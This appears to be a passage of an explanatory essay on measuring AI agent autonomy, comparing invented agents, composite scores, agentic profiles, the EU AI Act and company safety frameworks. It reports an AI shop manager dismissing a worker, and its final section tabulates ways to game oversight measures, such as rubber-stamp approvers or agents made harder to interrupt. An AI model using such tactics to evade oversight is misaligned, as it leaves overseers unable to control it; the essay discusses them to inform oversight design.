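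Authority over people has the same ambiguity. Andon Labs also runs a shop in San Francisco with an AI manager called Luna. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. The power to dismiss someone is a lot of influence over them, but Luna had it because Andon Labs gave it the job. Luna also had human help in using it, since someone had to remind it of the shop's policy, which it had written itself and then forgotten.

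Most autonomous work brings the agent no lasting gain in resources. The agent that repaired auth.ts finished with the same access it started with, and would have even if the repair had taken all night and involved a hundred important decisions. It would score zero for resource acquisition, as would an agent that asked its user before every step.

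## Can the measures be combined into one number?

Combining the measures would be easy if they usually put agents in the same order, since any one of them could then stand in for the rest. Four invented agents show how much the order can differ:

- A test-runner works through a fixed list of software tests from 10 p.m. to 8 a.m. and writes a report.
- A trading agent buys and sells shares for a fund. Each price movement starts a turn of about five seconds. A person has to approve only very large orders, about one a day.
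- A research agent works on an open scientific question and asks a scientist for advice every hour.
- An office assistant drafts emails and documents for its user to edit. It has permission to send email, pay invoices and delete shared files, but it asks before doing any of these.

The table gives each agent a plausible figure for every measure, with its rank in brackets. The levels come from Feng and colleagues, and the permission scores use the weights that Sharma and colleagues gave to single calls.

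| Measure | Test-runner | Trading agent | Research agent | Office assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running time per turn | 10 hours (1) | 5 seconds (4) | 1 hour (2) | 3 minutes (3) |
| Steps between interventions | 600 (2) | 4,000 (1) | 120 (3) | 4 (4) |
| Level of autonomy | 5 (1) | 4 (2) | 3 (3) | 2 (4) |
| Share of weighted decisions | 2% (4) | 50% (2) | 65% (1) | 20% (3) |
| Permission scope | 5 (4) | 29 (2) | 15 (3) | 86 (1) |
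| Deviations per occasion | 0% (4) | 2% (3) | 10% (1) | 5% (2) |
| Accounts, keys and servers gained | 0 (3=) | 0 (3=) | 2 (2) | 5 (1) |

Every agent ranks first on at least one measure. The trading agent has by far the shortest running time because each trade ends a turn, yet it takes more steps without a person than any other agent. The test-runner ranks first on running time and level but makes almost no decisions.

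Some ranks also depend on how a measure is defined. If permission scope counts only what an agent may do without asking, the office assistant drops from 86 to 5 and the trading agent comes first. If the last row counted money instead, the trading agent would probably come first there too because of its profits.

The measures may agree more often for real agents than for these four, but rankings of real products can also reverse. Presgraves (2026), in *The Autonomous Agency Scale*, rated six systems from 0 to 5 on seven dimensions, such as memory across sessions and goal formation. Each system got separate ratings for when it is working for a user and when it is idle. Manus, an agent for general tasks, averaged 2.43 while working and 0.71 while idle, and ChatGPT averaged 1.57 and 0.86. Manus therefore looks more autonomous than ChatGPT while working but slightly less autonomous while idle.

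The idle difference is one level on one of the seven dimensions, so a second rater's scores could easily remove it. Presgraves, the only rater, rated five of the six systems mainly from documentation. Presgraves developed the sixth, a companion called Airi, which came first on both averages.

### A score for supply-chain agents

Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment*, propose a single autonomy score for agents that manage supply chains:

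AS = w₁ × IR + w₂ × (1 − CR)

IR, the initiative rate, is the share of tasks that the agent generated itself, for example by breaking a goal into steps. CR, the consultation rate, is the share of tasks on which it asked a person or another system for information or approval, so 1 − CR is the share it completed without consultation. The weights w₁ and w₂ add up to 1.

Here is the score for the four invented agents under two choices of weights:

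| | IR | 1 − CR | Score with weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Score with weights 0.2 and 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test-runner | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.81 |
| Trading agent | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| Research agent | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Office assistant | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.28 |

The research agent ranks first with equal weights and third when initiative counts for only a fifth of the total. It leads when the weight on initiative is above about 0.44 and falls behind even the test-runner when that weight is below about 0.35. Trumpler and colleagues suggest emphasising initiative where it matters that agents generate their own tasks, and outside control in safety-critical or heavily regulated settings. A research laboratory and a financial regulator could therefore both follow this advice and rank the research and trading agents in opposite orders.

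Like a count of decisions, the score depends on how finely the work is divided. Suppose an agent receives three goals and breaks them into three tasks. Its initiative rate is 3 ÷ 6, or 50%. If it breaks the same goals into 27 smaller tasks, the rate is 27 ÷ 30, or 90%. If the agent requests approval once in each case, the equally weighted score rises from 0.67 to 0.93, although the agent has no more freedom than before.

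Trumpler and colleagues tested their score in the beer distribution game, a simulation in which a factory, a distributor, a wholesaler and a retailer each try to keep their costs down while orders and deliveries take weeks to arrive. A language model ran each company. The researchers varied one company's instructions at a time to match Feng and colleagues' five levels, with 12 runs per level for each company, or 240 in all.

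The scores averaged 0.83 and ranged from 0.33 to 0.97, with most near the top, even though the agent was told to work fully independently in only a fifth of the runs. Changing the instructions seems to have been a weak way to control autonomy. Higher scores went with lower costs for the distributor and higher costs for the retailer, and showed no clear relationship with costs for the other two companies. Trumpler and colleagues conclude that the score measures who makes the decisions, not how good the decisions are.

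The "user" in these runs was a simple function that approved every request. Asking for approval therefore lowered the agent's autonomy score without giving anyone control over the agent. The score is probably most useful for noticing changes in one system over time, as long as the score's weights and way of dividing tasks stay the same.

### Why averaging levels is doubtful

Averaging levels of autonomy can be misleading because, as with the levels for cars, the steps between them may not be equal. Suppose one company has two agents at Level 3, and another has one at Level 1 and one at Level 4. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first company's agents look more autonomous. But Syiem and Velloso (2026), in *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions*, point out that labels such as 1, 2, 7, 16 and 41 would carry the same information as 1 to 5. With those labels, the averages are 7 and 8.5, so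 the second company's agents look more autonomous.

Researchers disagree about how far this objection goes. Syiem and Velloso report that some consider averages of several related ratings robust enough for ordinary statistics, which would support averages like Presgraves's. Researchers agree much more widely that they shouldn't treat individual ratings this way. A company can avoid the problem by reporting how many of its agents are at each level.

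Any average also lets a reassuring score on one measure hide a dangerous score on another. *AgentAudit* (2026), a framework for testing how far people can trust an agent, combines ten scores into a total out of 100 but limits this effect with a cap. For example, if the security score is 29.9 or below, the total can't exceed 30. With equal weights, an agent with nine scores of 90 and a 20 for security would average 83, but the cap reduces its total to 30. The framework also reports all ten scores alongside the total. Its default weights still need to be tested against evidence.

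A measure of autonomy could have a similar rule for a few highly consequential powers. *Recursive Governance* (2026), a method for scoring agents' risk, gives the maximum impact score of 10 to any agent that can write directly to a trading system without human confirmation. The trading agent would get this score because it places its smaller orders without confirmation, even though each turn lasts only five seconds.

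### Profiles instead of scores

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, avoid weights by giving each system an "agentic profile" with four separate ratings from 0 to 5. Autonomy is the capacity to act without outside direction or control. Efficacy is how much the agent can change its environment, taking into account how consequential that environment is. Goal complexity runs from a single direct goal to many subgoals that the agent has to balance, and at the top to goals it generates itself. Generality is the range of tasks it can do well. They rate four systems:

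| | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, without tools | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet have the same autonomy rating, but AlphaGo can affect only a game, while Claude can operate a computer. Averaging each system's ratings would put Claude (3.25) close to the Waymo car (3.5) and hide that only the car can run someone over.

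Each rating informs a different decision about oversight. The autonomy rating helps determine how closely people need to monitor an agent, and the efficacy rating helps determine how strong its safety measures should be. More complex goals make it harder to check whether the agent is doing what people want. A very general agent may need rules that cover several industries. The profile applies only to a particular deployment, because a new tool can quickly raise a model's efficacy.

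The profile still combines some measures. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel derive efficacy from a grid of the agent's degree of control and the type of environment. An agent with limited control over physical objects and one with complete control over a simulation both score 3, though their mistakes would have very different consequences. The three types of environment are simulated, physical, and "mediated", in which the agent affects the world only through people. The trading agent doesn't fit any of these well, because it moves real money directly without touching a physical object.

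The ratings are also judgements. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest possible measurements, such as using empowerment to measure efficacy and the length of the required plan to measure goal complexity, but they acknowledge that choosing and validating the metrics remains a large task.

### Rules and forecasts need thresholds and trends

Even an accurate profile can be awkward to use, because a regulator has to decide whether a rule applies to an agent, and a forecaster needs a quantity to plot against time. Without weights, one system ranks above another only if it is at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. Only three of the six pairs in the table can be ranked this way. Claude ranks above ChatGPT-3.5 and AlphaGo, and the Waymo car ranks above AlphaGo. The Waymo car and Claude can't be ranked against each other, since the car is higher on autonomy and efficacy but lower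 on generality.

A rule can avoid this by setting a threshold on each dimension that matters. For example, it could require continuous monitoring of any agent that scores 4 or above on both autonomy and efficacy, which would cover the Waymo car and none of the others. Setting thresholds takes as much judgement as choosing weights, but the judgement is easier to see and argue about.

Forecasters could plot each dimension separately, but a six-level scale makes a poor trend line. A system could improve for two years and stay at Level 3, then reach Level 4 after a small change. Forecasters need a finer measure such as METR's time horizon, even though it covers only part of what they want to know.

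### What the EU AI Act asks

The EU's AI Act uses both a single number and a broader assessment. Article 51, as published on ai-act-law.eu, presumes that a general-purpose AI model has "high impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The European Commission's *Recital 111* explains that the amount of computation approximates capability. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, after an overall assessment of criteria that include its level of autonomy, its tools and its number of users.

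A fixed threshold is easy to apply but can go out of date. Drafters of the AI Act's code of practice wrote, in a statement in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, that the 10²⁵ threshold may have been appropriate when only a handful of models exceeded it, but might soon stop serving its purpose. They had assumed that the systemic-risk obligations would apply to only about 5–15 companies.

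The AI Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the rules for AI systems and general-purpose models cover agents, and that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive when the Commission considers whether it poses systemic risk. Companies with models that pose systemic risk must also consider autonomy when they manage risks. According to a summary by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, the code of practice requires these companies always to assess the risk of losing control of a model, and to examine the degree of human oversight as a possible source of risk.

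Separate rules cover "high-risk" systems, a status that depends on the potential harm to health, safety and fundamental rights, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026). An agent could therefore be very autonomous without being high-risk, as the test-runner probably would be. The law requires oversight of high-risk systems to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use" (European Commission, *Article 14*). The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, override it and stop it safely, and its provider must help them stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much.

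Article 14 focuses more on whether people can exercise control than on the level of autonomy, and it doesn't specify how to measure that level. Neither running time nor a count of interventions can establish whether people can exercise control. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests that range from simple checklists to expensive experiments. A checklist can confirm that a stop button exists, but finding out whether anyone would press it takes an experiment like Anthropic's coding study, which used planted dangerous commands.

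### What company safety frameworks ask

Companies' safety frameworks mostly cover what a model can do, not how independently people let it work. Presgraves notes that the 2025 version of OpenAI's framework sets risk thresholds for biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, but treats long-range autonomy as a research category. In its 2026 risk reports, Anthropic similarly considered how far its models could automate AI research.

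Presgraves objects that both companies deal with autonomy only where it becomes dangerous and have no scale for lower levels. That seems a reasonable limit for a policy about catastrophic risk. A more practical problem is that a capability threshold is the same for every deployment of a model, so it can't reveal that the office assistant has more access than it needs or that nobody reads the trading agent's logs.

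### Different purposes need different measures

Forecasters need one quantity that researchers measure in the same way for years. The time horizon suits forecasts of capability. The closest equivalent for exercised autonomy would be the agent's share of the weighted decisions on a fixed set of jobs. A composite score is risky for forecasting because any change to its weights makes new scores incomparable with old ones.

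Feng and colleagues' levels and the reasons people intervene are more useful to a product designer. If the research agent's scientist gives useful advice at one in ten check-ins, the designer might make the check-ins less frequent. If the scientist changes the plan every time, the check-ins should probably stay hourly. A single autonomy score would be the same in both cases.

Liability concerns a particular event, so averages are nearly irrelevant. If the trading agent loses a client's savings on one order, permission records can show whether the order was within its limits, and decision attribution can help show which choices the agent made on its own.

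People who design safeguards mainly need to know the worst that an agent could do before someone stops it. They would naturally start with the permissions it can use without asking, then look at its deviation rate and any resources it keeps. The office assistant's most important safeguard is the requirement to ask before sending, paying or deleting, because without it the assistant's unsupervised scope would rise from 5 to 86.

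### Who can see the data and how people could game it

Some of the measures need data that few people have, and all of them become less reliable once someone has a reason to influence the result. A startup may want its agent to look as autonomous as possible to investors, while a bank may want the same agent to look closely supervised to a regulator.

| Measure | Who can see the data | How someone could game it |
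|---|---|---|
| Running time | The agent's developer or operator | Use a slower model, or split a job into short turns |
| Steps between interventions | The developer, operator and user | Split up actions, or make the agent harder to interrupt |
| Level of autonomy | Anyone who can inspect the design or code | Add an approval step that nobody takes seriously |
| Weighted decisions | Anyone with the full transcripts | Have the user confirm choices the agent has already made |
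| Permission scope | The organisation that grants access | Move permissions to a subagent |
| Deviation | Anyone with both the instructions and the logs | Write instructions too vague to break |
| Resources gained | The owner, banks and hosting companies | Hold accounts in another company's name |

Developers have the best view of how people use agents. Anthropic could attribute decisions in Claude Code because it had session records from about 235,000 people. Outsiders can inspect the code of open-source agents, as Cihon and colleagues did, but they can't tell from the code what users approve. Developers, however, may be unable to see the safeguards that a customer has added. A bank sees only the payments. Combining all seven measures would require someone to bring these records together, which would be difficult and could threaten users' privacy.

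Duration is especially easy to inflate. *Intelligence Impact Quotient (IIQ)* (2026), a proposed score for how much AI affects an organisation, rewards both the number of steps an agent takes without intervention and the hours it is active. To limit the advantage of long runs, it multiplies the score by

A = 1 + γ ln(1 + U)

where U is a weighted total of steps and hours and γ sets how much autonomy counts. If γ is 1 and U doubles from 10 to 20, the multiplier rises from 3.4 to 4.0, or by about 19%. The score also gives less credit for launching the same workflow again. These rules make padding less profitable, but a team could still raise its score by choosing an agent that takes more steps to do the same work.

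People can game a composite score in several ways, and they can choose the easiest. Suppose the fund wants its trading agent to look less autonomous. It installs a program that approves every trade and counts each approval as a consultation, which Trumpler and colleagues' definition allows because the other party can be software. The agent's equally weighted score drops from 0.65 to 0.15, below the office assistant's, although it still makes exactly the same trades. A regulator could detect this by inserting a few orders that any competent approver would refuse.
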